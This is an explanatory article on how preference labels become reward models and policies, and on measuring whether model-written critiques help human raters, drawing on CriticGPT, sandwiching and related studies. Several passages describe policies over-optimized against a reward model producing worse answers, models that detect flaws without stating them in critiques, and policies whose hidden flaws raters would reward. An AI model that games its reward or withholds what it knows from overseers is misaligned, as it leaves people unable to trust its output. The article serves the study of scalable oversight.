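# Stronger evaluators and critique assistance for learned reward models: from label accuracy to policy quality

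## How preference labels become a reward model and then a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and record which one is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. The language model, called the policy at this stage, is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Early work applied RLHF to video games and simulated robots. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, made the method widely known.

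RLHF is used for tasks whose goal is hard to write down as a rule, such as summarization, where no simple program can check whether a summary keeps what matters in the original. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows a model's initial pass over web text into three methods: instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer questions by imitation; preference training, where RLHF dominates; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, as it could for a sum. Most recent innovation has been in verifiable rewards, but where nobody can write a program to check the answers, a person or a model still has to judge them.

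### Collecting the labels

The process starts with a set of prompts. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues took most of the prompts from requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors as raters. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the raters ranked answers written by models. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

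A preference label records that, for a given prompt, answer A is better than answer B. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected these labels directly by showing raters a Reddit post with two summaries and asking them to pick the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 such comparisons. These labels are quick to give, but they don't record how much better A is or why.

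### From labels to a reward model

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which each answer has a score r and the probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

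The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. In place of the layer that selects the next word, engineers put one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training then minimizes the following loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is reversed. Minimizing it finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The formula has no term for whether a label is correct, so mistaken labels count the same as correct ones.

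### From a reward model to a policy

Once the reward model exists, the policy can train without any further human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 new prompts at this stage, with no labels attached. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (in both OpenAI projects, proximal policy optimization or PPO) changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximize is

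average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of its starting point, which is normally the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and limits how much it can change to increase reward. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, outside which the scores may be unreliable.

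Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same reward model. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy stays the same, although engineers can also fine-tune it on the winning answers. A larger n optimizes the output more strongly for the reward model's score, much as a smaller β does in reinforcement learning. Other methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on labelled pairs.

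Developers usually repeat these steps. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so RLHF is better understood as a continuing process. Ouyang and colleagues already collected some of their comparisons on answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning, though most were on answers from models fine-tuned on demonstrations.

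### Example: one pair from label to policy

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of an email that moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. Answer A reads "The meeting is now on Thursday." Answer B reads "The meeting is on Tuesday, and all are welcome." A rater correctly labels A as better.

Partway through training, the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A wins is σ(0.8), or 69%. The loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had picked B by mistake, the loss would be −log 0.31, or 1.17. The mistaken label would also change the scores more, because the size of the loss's slope is one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the mistaken one. How much such errors cancel out over a whole dataset depends on their pattern.

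Suppose a policy can write only these two answers and starts by writing each half the time. The best policy under the objective above multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). With β at 1, it writes A 69% of the time. With β at 0.4, it writes A 88% of the time; the average reward rises from the starting policy's 0.80 to 1.10, and the penalty offsets 0.13 of that gain. With β at 0.1, it writes A more than 99.9% of the time.

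The reward model scored A only moderately higher, but optimization produced a policy that almost always gives A. If the scores had been reversed, the same arithmetic would have produced a policy that almost always gives the wrong day. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that seemingly minor errors in learning a reward model from preferences can grow during policy optimization.

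### Label accuracy, reward-model accuracy and policy quality

Better judging can improve the preference labels, the reward model trained on them, and the policy trained with that reward model, but it is easy to mistake a measured improvement in one for an improvement in another.

Label accuracy is the share of preference labels that match the correct judgment. Measuring it requires reference labels, which establish the correct judgment by other means. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the reference labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as the probability, over pairs of answers, that the reward model's score difference has the same sign as the true difference in reward, regardless of the size of the difference. Policy quality is how good the policy's answers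 are by a measure other than the training signal, such as human raters' choices between those answers and another model's.

The two OpenAI projects reported figures close to each of these.

| | Stiennon and colleagues: summaries | Ouyang and colleagues: instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time | Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time |
| Reward model | 66.5% agreement with raters on news summaries, a type of text absent from its training | 72.4% on raters in the training group, 69.6% on raters outside it |
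| Policy | Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time | Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter policy's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time |

These percentages measure different things. Two raters can agree on the wrong answer, so agreement between raters doesn't measure label accuracy. The 77% comes closer if the researchers' judgments are taken as correct, but the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The policy's win rates depend on the model it is compared with, and the 85% fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt. Part of the margin in both comparisons comes from the demonstrations rather than the labels.

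Each quantity can also change independently of the others. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised reward-model accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%, though neither change makes the labels more accurate. Reward models can also add their own errors to the raters' errors. When they tested edits that improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model ranked it higher only 62.6% of the time. This suggests that the reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than the evaluators were.

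An improvement at one step may not carry over to the next, as a hypothetical example shows. A reward model for code is tested on 100 pairs of programs. In 50 pairs, one of the programs crashes. In the other 50, both run, but one gives wrong results on rare inputs. Raters label 45 of the crash pairs and 30 of the rare-input pairs correctly, so label accuracy is 75%. With a better checklist, they label all 50 crash pairs correctly, and label accuracy rises to 80%. The reward model may still not improve, because if the five errors were random, the other labels had already trained it to score crashing programs low.

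The developers then switch to a larger reward model. It ranks all 50 crash pairs correctly, up from 48 with the old one, which raises reward-model accuracy from 78% to 80%. Policy quality may not change, because a policy fine-tuned on good demonstrations rarely writes a program that crashes. Its answers differ on rare inputs, and the new reward model ranks 30 of the 50 rare-input pairs correctly, the same as the old one.

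A reward model's accuracy means little without the prompts and answers it was measured on. Razin and colleagues note that during training the reward model scores only the training prompts and the policy's own answers, which may differ considerably from those in a public benchmark. In the experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted which reward model would train the better policy much less reliably than accuracy on examples from the training set. How well accuracy predicts results also depends on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that accuracy strongly predicted results in best-of-n sampling, but that for reinforcement learning it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model descended from the same base model. The gap between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and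 the quality of the policy it trains is now called the "proxy gap", and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) treats it as a recurring problem in the field.

### Strengthening the evaluator

The scalar reward model is only one kind of evaluator. A generative reward model works through an answer in writing before it gives a score or a choice. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any judge that generates its verdict as text. It distinguishes "Thinking" judges, which reason first, from "Answer-Only" judges, which output just the letter A or B. An AI judge is a language model prompted to assess answers. It can supply the reward directly or produce labels in place of human raters.

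Developers who want better judgments than unaided raters provide have four main options:

- Critiques: a model, called the critic, writes down what is wrong with an answer, and the human rater or the reward model reads this before judging.
- AI labels: an AI judge does part or all of the labelling. This is cheap to scale, but the labels may inherit the judge's biases.
- Expertise: the raters know the subject, or have more training and time for the task.
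- Richer feedback: the rater marks the faulty passage, explains the choice or edits the answer, instead of only choosing between two answers.

The argument for all four is that better judgments should produce more accurate labels, which should produce a more accurate reward model and, in turn, a better policy. Do better judgments lead to a better policy in practice, and does the gain remain once the policy is optimized hard against the improved evaluator?

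Many studies measure one link and assume the others. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on answers with model-written critiques attached and scored them by test accuracy, assuming in a footnote that higher accuracy goes with better policies after RLHF. That assumption can fail. In creative writing, Raychev and colleagues found that Thinking judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every model size, yet the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The ratings came from a larger learned evaluator rather than people, and the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the result does not show whether reasoning itself caused the difference.

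Even when better labels produce a better reward model, optimizing a policy too hard against it can undo the gain. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties to allow more optimization. Raters liked the summaries better at first, but quality fell with further optimization, and eventually higher reward model scores went with worse summaries.

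## Establishing the correct label when measuring rater accuracy

Reference labels are hardest to get on the tasks where raters most need help. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, describes this difficulty for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Researchers testing an oversight method have to verify that it led to the right verdicts, which are hard for people to determine on those tasks.

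Suppose a rater approves a program, then reads a model-written critique that describes a bug and changes the verdict to "faulty". The critique corrected a mistake if the bug is real and caused one if it isn't. The recorded label is the same either way, and a second rater of the same ability may also miss a real bug or believe a false critique. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, faced this problem when they gave labelers model-written critiques of summaries. They could not use the number of critiques that labelers accepted to distinguish valid critiques of poor summaries from misleading critiques of good ones.

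Researchers avoid the circularity by taking the reference label from a source with some advantage over the rater. Someone who planted an error knows where it is, a program can run the code, an expert knows the subject, and a panel can outvote one careless member. Each source works only for some tasks or kinds of error.

### Planting errors on purpose

Saunders and colleagues used summaries that answer a question about one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. A labeler read the passage, wrote the questions, answered them honestly, and then wrote a misleading summary. The misleading summary was supposed to contain a severe flaw that made it clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to detect, such as contradicting something the text only implies or omitting an important detail that is easy to overlook. The labeler also described the flaw in an "intended critique", usually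 one per summary.

Other labelers, who had not seen the passage before, then wrote as many critiques of the summary as they could, with or without model-written critiques to help them. The labeler who had written the misleading summary checked whether the other labelers' critiques included the intended one and whether each of the rest was valid. Labelers found the intended critique 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. This measure doesn't depend on how persuasive the critiques were, because the summary's writer had chosen the flaw in advance.

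The procedure also provides reference labels for comparisons. Each honest summary is paired with a misleading one by the same writer, so a rater or a model should prefer the honest one. Saunders and colleagues used these pairs to test how well their models could discriminate, because they wanted a reference that didn't rely on people finding the flaws.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, adapted the idea to computer code and called it tampering. Their contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, by their own account. The procedure ran as follows:

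1. A contractor received a programming request and ChatGPT's answer to it.
2. The contractor edited the code to introduce a subtle bug. In one example, a function that should create n separate lists instead creates n references to a single list, so a change to one changes them all.
3. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. This description became the reference.
4. The contractor ran a critic on the altered code and verified that it missed the bug in at least one of three samples. If the critic caught the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to try a trickier one.
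5. Contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each critique pointed out the planted bug.

McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule in step 4, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also found that contractors tended to overrate critiques they had written themselves, so no contractor rated their own critiques in the evaluations.

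When researchers plant a difficult, severe error in an answer that otherwise resembles a model's, they know where the error is. Planting also makes the raters' task more definite. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained nitpicks or described problems that did not exist.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

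People plant bugs that they can think of, describe and hide in a few lines, but models may make other kinds of mistakes. McAleese and colleagues list this difference as a key limitation, and there is some evidence from training their own critic that it matters. During reinforcement learning, mostly on code with planted bugs, the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones.

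The rule in step 4 also makes the surviving bugs harder for the filtering critic than the bugs contractors first thought of. A critic that catches a particular bug 90% of the time will catch it in all three samples 73% of the time, so most such bugs would fail the check. A bug that it catches half the time passes in 87.5% of cases. A comparison with another critic may therefore be biased against the critic that did the filtering. McAleese and colleagues changed the filtering critic twice during data collection, from ChatGPT to early versions of their own model, which spreads this effect over several models but does not remove it.

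Tampering may also make code look odd, so a rater could flag it without understanding the bug. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tampered from untampered code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better, so the tampering was not trivially easy to detect.

A test set made up only of planted errors measures how many flaws raters catch, but not how often they reject sound answers. Suppose unaided raters catch 80% of flawed answers and wrongly reject 20% of sound ones. With a critic's help, they catch 95% but wrongly reject 30%. Their accuracy on planted errors rises by 15 points, but in a pool where one answer in ten is flawed, their overall accuracy falls from 80% to 72.5%. A test of label accuracy therefore also needs sound answers, in roughly the proportion that raters will meet in practice.

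### Using errors that someone has already found

Developers can avoid artificial errors by collecting answers in which an earlier rater found a fault. McAleese and colleagues took programming answers from ChatGPT's training data that the original rater had scored low and criticized for a clear problem. A model had made these mistakes without being prompted to, and the rater had already described each one in writing.

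However, a person managed to spot every bug in such a set, so it leaves out the bugs that all raters overlooked, which are the main reason for wanting better evaluators. Consistent with this, contractors wrote comprehensive critiques more often for the previously detected bugs than for the planted ones, and the planted bugs were more severe. A gain on both sets is more convincing than a gain on either alone, because the natural bugs are too easy and the harder ones were planted.

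### Automatic answer checkers

For some tasks, a program can determine which answer is correct. Saunders and colleagues built four such tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing lists of words, and wrote code that checked both the answers and the critiques of them. McAleese and colleagues used competition programming problems that came with test suites. They paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and asked contractors to pick the correct one within 20 minutes without running any code. Each choice has the same form as a preference label, so the share of correct choices measures label accuracy directly.

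Automatic checkers are cheap to run and consistent, and persuasive wording doesn't affect their results. But a test suite checks only the inputs it contains, so a program that fails on a rare input can still pass. A more basic limitation is that developers don't need human raters where a checker exists, so measurements of rater accuracy on these tasks are useful only if they carry over to tasks without one.

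It can also be difficult to build a test that is hard enough for raters but not too hard for the model assisting them. McAleese and colleagues had to sample many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and their critics did not significantly help on those pairs. They suspect this was because finding the solutions took far more computation than writing one critique of each.

### Expert labels and the sandwiching design

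Experts can supply reference labels for tasks that no program can check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) presents an experimental design for this called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability, which falls between that of non-experts, who understand the task but cannot perform or judge it reliably without help, and that of experts, who can do both. The model has most of the knowledge the task requires but does not use it reliably.

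The non-experts use the model and the oversight technique being tested until they are satisfied with the model's performance. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts evaluate how well the non-experts did, and researchers can then revise the technique and repeat the cycle. The experts must stay out until the evaluation because the technique is meant for future tasks on which there will be no experts to ask, and success with expert help wouldn't show that the technique works without it.

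Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which an existing answer key replaced the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialized exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. This time limit created the gap in ability artificially, so an "expert" on these questions is anyone who has read the whole story. Assisted participants scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided.

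The study had only five participants and 100 questions per task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group. The excluded participant on MMLU had scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four, and the one on QuALITY had scored 89%, against 49%. Both had beaten the model's best result, so they did not meet the study's condition that participants know less than the model. The results therefore apply to people who are weaker than the assistant, not to a rating workforce that includes some stronger people.

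Sandwiching also depends on experts who are better than the model. McAleese and colleagues expected models to soon reach the point where even seasoned experts could not reliably assess their output. Even before then, some questions may span too many fields for any single expert to answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes collecting "complementary labels" from specialists, each of which rules out one option. Suppose a question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, each with equal probability. A model that answers wrongly then picks the excluded option a third of the time, so its accuracy is one minus three times the rate at which it picks excluded options. If it does so on 10% of the questions, its accuracy is 70%. Complementary labels carry less information than full answers, and at 70% accuracy it takes nearly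 four times as many of them to estimate accuracy with the same precision.

### Panels of raters

The last option is to have several raters judge the same item and take the majority verdict. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. A panel can therefore be much more accurate than its members, without experts or checkers.

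In practice, raters' errors are rarely independent, because some items are hard for everyone. Suppose the same five raters are each right 95% of the time on half of the items and 55% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 75%, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time. On an item that only 40% of raters judge correctly, the majority of a panel of five is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters were 75.1% accurate individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Independent errors would have given a much larger gain.

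Jain and colleagues had three raters from a separate pool, trained in fact-checking, judge each sentence, and used the majority verdict as the reference label. The team reviewed some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate. They had raters judge single sentences instead of whole answers because good reference labels were easier to collect that way, and they dropped any sentence that at least one of the three raters thought did not need assessment. These choices improve the reference labels, but they also make the test less like the long, ambiguous answers that raters often have to judge.

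### How errors in the reference shrink a measured gain

None of these sources is perfect, so it matters what a wrong reference label does to the result. Take a choice between two answers. The rater is right with probability a. The reference is wrong with probability e, independently of whether the rater is right. The two agree if both are right or if both are wrong, since with only two options two wrong choices are the same choice:

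measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If the reference label is wrong a fraction e of the time, each one-point gain in a rater's true accuracy raises measured accuracy by only 1 − 2e points. That gain is a full point when the reference is perfect and zero when it is wrong half the time, in which case every rater scores 50%.

When the reference label is the majority vote of five independent raters, its error rate e is 10.4%, and the measured gain in accuracy is 0.79 times the true gain. If a critic raises raters' true accuracy from 75% to 80%, measured accuracy rises from 69.8% to 73.8%, a gain of about 4 points instead of 5. A perfect rater would score 89.6%.

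The loss of one point seems small, but it makes the gain considerably harder to detect. In an experiment that compares unaided with assisted raters, the number of labels needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two measured accuracies. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a perfect reference, a rise from 75% to 80% takes about 1,100 labels per group. With the panel as reference, it takes about 2,000. The panel also needs five judgments for every reference label.

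In an early experiment, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques made a single rater's comparisons more accurate, using the judgments of panels of five unassisted people as the reference. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, while model-written ones gave a small improvement within the noise. They stopped the experiment because this set-up needed much more labelling before any effect became visible.

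If e is known, the formula can be reversed to recover the true accuracy: a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). This corrects the size of the gain but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the division enlarges the random error by the same factor. If e is unknown, the true accuracy can't be recovered, because there is one equation with two unknowns. A measured accuracy of 70% could come from a rater who is right 70% of the time if the reference is perfect, 75% if the reference is wrong 10% of the time, or 90% if it is wrong 25% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that, when humans check model outputs, the true accuracy generally cannot be determined from a single noisy label per output if the labelers' reliability is unknown. It recommends repeated labels, expert adjudication or a procedure for resolving disagreements, and counting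 their cost as part of the cost of the reference.

Checking a sample by hand is one way to estimate e. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims made in peer reviews, labels most of its claims automatically. People labelled 300 of these claims, and the automatic labels matched their consensus on 271, or 90.3%. If the consensus is correct, e is about 10%, give or take roughly three points. Measured gains shrink slightly less here than in the formula above, because the labels have four possible values and two wrong labels need not match. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong values, gains would appear at about 87% of their true size. The automatic labels matched the consensus about equally often for objective claims and for the rest. This comparison is useful because an average can hide a group of items with much worse labels.

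### Errors that the rater and the reference share

The formula for shrinkage assumes that the rater and the reference make their mistakes independently. Shared mistakes do more damage, because the rater gets credit for them. Let u be the rater's error rate and c the share of items on which both the rater and the reference are wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

measured accuracy = 1 − u − e + 2c

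If the reference labels come from people who used the same critic as the assisted raters, both groups tend to make the same mistakes where the critic is wrong. The table shows how a reference that is wrong 10% of the time affects measured rater accuracy.

| Raters | True accuracy | Share of the reference's errors that raters repeat | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 75% | 25% (independent errors) | 70% |
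| Assisted, real gain | 80% | 20% (independent errors) | 74% |
| Assisted, no gain | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Assisted, no gain | 75% | 100% | 85% |
| Assisted, real loss | 70% | 100% | 80% |

Assisted raters who have not improved, but repeat half of the reference's errors, show a larger gain than raters who improved by five points. In the last row, raters became worse but appear to have gained ten points. A larger experiment can make up for independent errors, which hide part of a true gain, but when raters share the reference's errors it only makes the false result more statistically certain.

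Shared errors can also hide an improvement. If unaided people write the reference labels, they will miss many of the same subtle flaws as unaided raters. An assisted rater who finds such a flaw will then disagree with the reference, so the rater's correct label counts as a mistake.

Benchmarks increasingly use models to produce the reference labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against relying on AI judges, but reports using one to label part of its own benchmark. People labelled 15 of the 54 groups of test cases, and a strong model labelled the other 39 after being adjusted until its scores came within 0.3 points of the human scores on average. For most of that benchmark, the results therefore measure agreement with a model. An average difference of 0.3 doesn't rule out consistent errors on particular kinds of answer, which another model is likely to share.

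Repeated labeling doesn't solve this problem either. Two independent labelers who are each wrong 10% of the time agree on 82% of two-way choices, so their error rate can be calculated from how often they disagree. But labelers who make the same mistakes always agree, and so appear perfect. Finding shared errors requires a reference from a source with different weaknesses, such as experts who have not seen the critic's output or a program that runs the code.

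### Tasks on which reasonable people differ

Measuring rater accuracy requires a correct label, which many preference comparisons may not have. Two careful raters can disagree about which of two poems is better, or how much background a news summary should include. Saunders and colleagues note that on subjective tasks it may be impossible to write an answer nobody can criticize, unless someone first specifies how to resolve disagreements.

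On questions of taste or values, a majority vote can still produce a label, but accuracy measured against that label is easy to misread. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a randomly chosen member of that population agrees with the majority 60% of the time without having made any mistake. If AI assistance then persuades everyone to choose A, measured accuracy rises to 100% because the raters have become more uniform, even though nobody has corrected an error. Expert labels raise a similar difficulty, because the experts may want something different from the people whose preferences the policy is supposed to follow.

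There are several usable references for such tasks, and each changes what "accuracy" means:

- Developers can write down a standard and have trained reviewers settle disputed cases under it. Accuracy then means applying the standard correctly, whether or not the standard is a good one.
- The reference can be the distribution of views in a chosen population. A rating process is accurate if it reproduces the 60:40 split.
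- A rater's quick verdict can be compared with the same person's verdict after more time and information. This allows for differences between people, but the additional information must not come from the critic under test.
- The factual parts of the judgment can be scored separately. Whether a summary gives the wrong date has a correct answer, even if its tone is a matter of taste.

Scoring the factual parts of a judgment separately makes most of the earlier methods usable again, since researchers can plant a wrong date or ask an expert whether a date is right. But a gain on the factual parts doesn't show whether raters improved on the rest of the judgment, and the preference label used to train the reward model still reflects both.

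## Showing model-written critiques to human raters

A critique points out a specific flaw, so the rater only has to check whether that flaw is real. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". The model's code checks whether the file's path starts with the text "/safedir", so it wrongly accepts "/safedir2/passwords", which is outside the folder. A rater could read the function several times without thinking of this case, but can confirm it quickly once a critique mentions it.

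The argument for critiques depends on flaws being easier to check than to find, and Saunders and colleagues warn that this isn't true for every task. For example, a critique of an answer about how to solve climate change may raise an economic question that is as hard to judge as the answer itself. The critic must also find flaws that raters miss without reporting too many that don't exist.

### Learning to critique by imitation

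Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by imitation. Labelers read model-written answers and wrote critiques, each describing one specific flaw, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model to reproduce these critiques. The training data included about 15,000 critiques of summaries. The same model also learned to write summaries and to predict whether a labeler would find any flaw in an answer and whether a labeler would consider a critique valid and helpful. The last prediction gives each critique a helpfulness score. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained by imitation is unlikely to produce a critique that no labeler would have written.

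In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, with the scores displayed. Labelers could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

Assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws than unassisted ones in about the same time. On the misleading summaries, assistance raised the share of planted flaws found from 27% to 45%. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, against 73% for unassisted labelers, so the extra critiques were nearly as reliable as the rest. But with more critiques overall, assisted labelers also made more invalid ones. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from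 about 0.23 to 0.39.

Labelers also found more flaws when they were shown more critiques. In an earlier trial, they found 0.74 flaws per summary in 6.3 minutes without help, 1.06 in 5.8 minutes with four critiques, and 1.31 in 6.3 minutes with eight.

Assisted labelers found more major and critical flaws, but most of the additional flaws were minor, and many concerned information missing from the summary. They also criticized 78% of the model-written summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. It is unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate, because these summaries had no reference ratings. Lower ratings also don't necessarily change preference labels. If critiques lower the ratings of both answers in a pair equally, the rater still prefers the same one.

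### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A critic can help a rater only with flaws that it puts into words. To estimate how much a model detects but leaves out of its critiques, Saunders and colleagues compared three of its abilities:

- Generation (G): the model writes one answer.
- Discrimination (D): the model writes two answers and keeps the one it scores as less likely to contain a flaw.
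- Critique (C): the model writes two answers and one critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and keeps the answer with the less severe criticism.

Generation, discrimination and critique can be compared by the quality of the resulting answers, for example by how often the answer chosen from a pair beats one picked at random from the same pair. Generation scores 50% by definition. A perfect chooser scores 75%, because half the time the random answer is the chosen one, which counts as half a win. If discrimination scored 62% and critique 57%, the model would be five points better at choosing answers by itself than at helping a person choose through its critiques.

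For summaries, discrimination did better than critique. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques but also discriminated better, so the gap was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues infer that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. Results were mixed on tasks with automatic checkers. Discrimination did better on a logic problem, while critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. In these tasks a program verified each critique, so the critique method had correct information that the discriminator lacked.

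The gap measures hidden knowledge only indirectly. Saunders and colleagues note that a discriminator might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler makes more mistakes, without detecting any flaw in the answer. A discriminator can also miss what a critic finds. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to detect code with planted bugs, then looked at the 10% of cases on which the largest one was most confidently wrong. Critics caught the bug in about 54% of them.

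The comparison between critique and generation also matters for RLHF. If a policy can write answers whose flaws no critic can explain, raters would reward those answers even with a critic's help, and training would favor them. Saunders and colleagues present this argument as highly speculative.

### Learning to critique by reinforcement learning

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF instead of imitation. They started from a model in the GPT-4 family and applied much the same method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, except that the outputs were critiques of code:

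1. Contractors planted bugs in most of the programs.
2. The model wrote several critiques of each program.
3. Contractors ranked three of these critiques along with one made from their own description of the planted bug.
4. A reward model learned to predict the rankings of overall quality.
5. PPO trained the critic to write critiques that this reward model scored highly.

Reinforcement learning lets a critic improve on the critiques people write, because contractors only need to recognize a good critique. McAleese and colleagues estimate that getting the same result on code with planted bugs by making the model larger would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training compute. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

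After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT made fewer but more reliable claims. On bugs that had occurred naturally, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search that produces longer critiques without retraining the model. A CriticGPT critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search makes the model begin a new quotation, samples four continuations and keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores. It repeats this for four rounds, which yields 28 candidate critiques, and selects the one with the highest value of

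reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while another quotes five and has a score of 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the short critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. Raising the bonus to 0.3 makes the long one rank higher, with 1.9 against 1.6.

A larger length bonus produces a longer list of complaints, which is more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that do not exist. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best policy. Finding out would take a separate round of labelling and training for each setting, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

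### Critics and contractors working together

Contractors reviewing code without help could run it and consult reference manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ChatGPT each still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They do not claim that the contractors represent the best human reviewers.

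Assisted contractors received a form already filled in with CriticGPT's critique. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. On naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred the assisted critiques to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unassisted human ones 62.8% of the time, so the overall preferences don't show that human reviewers improved on the critic.

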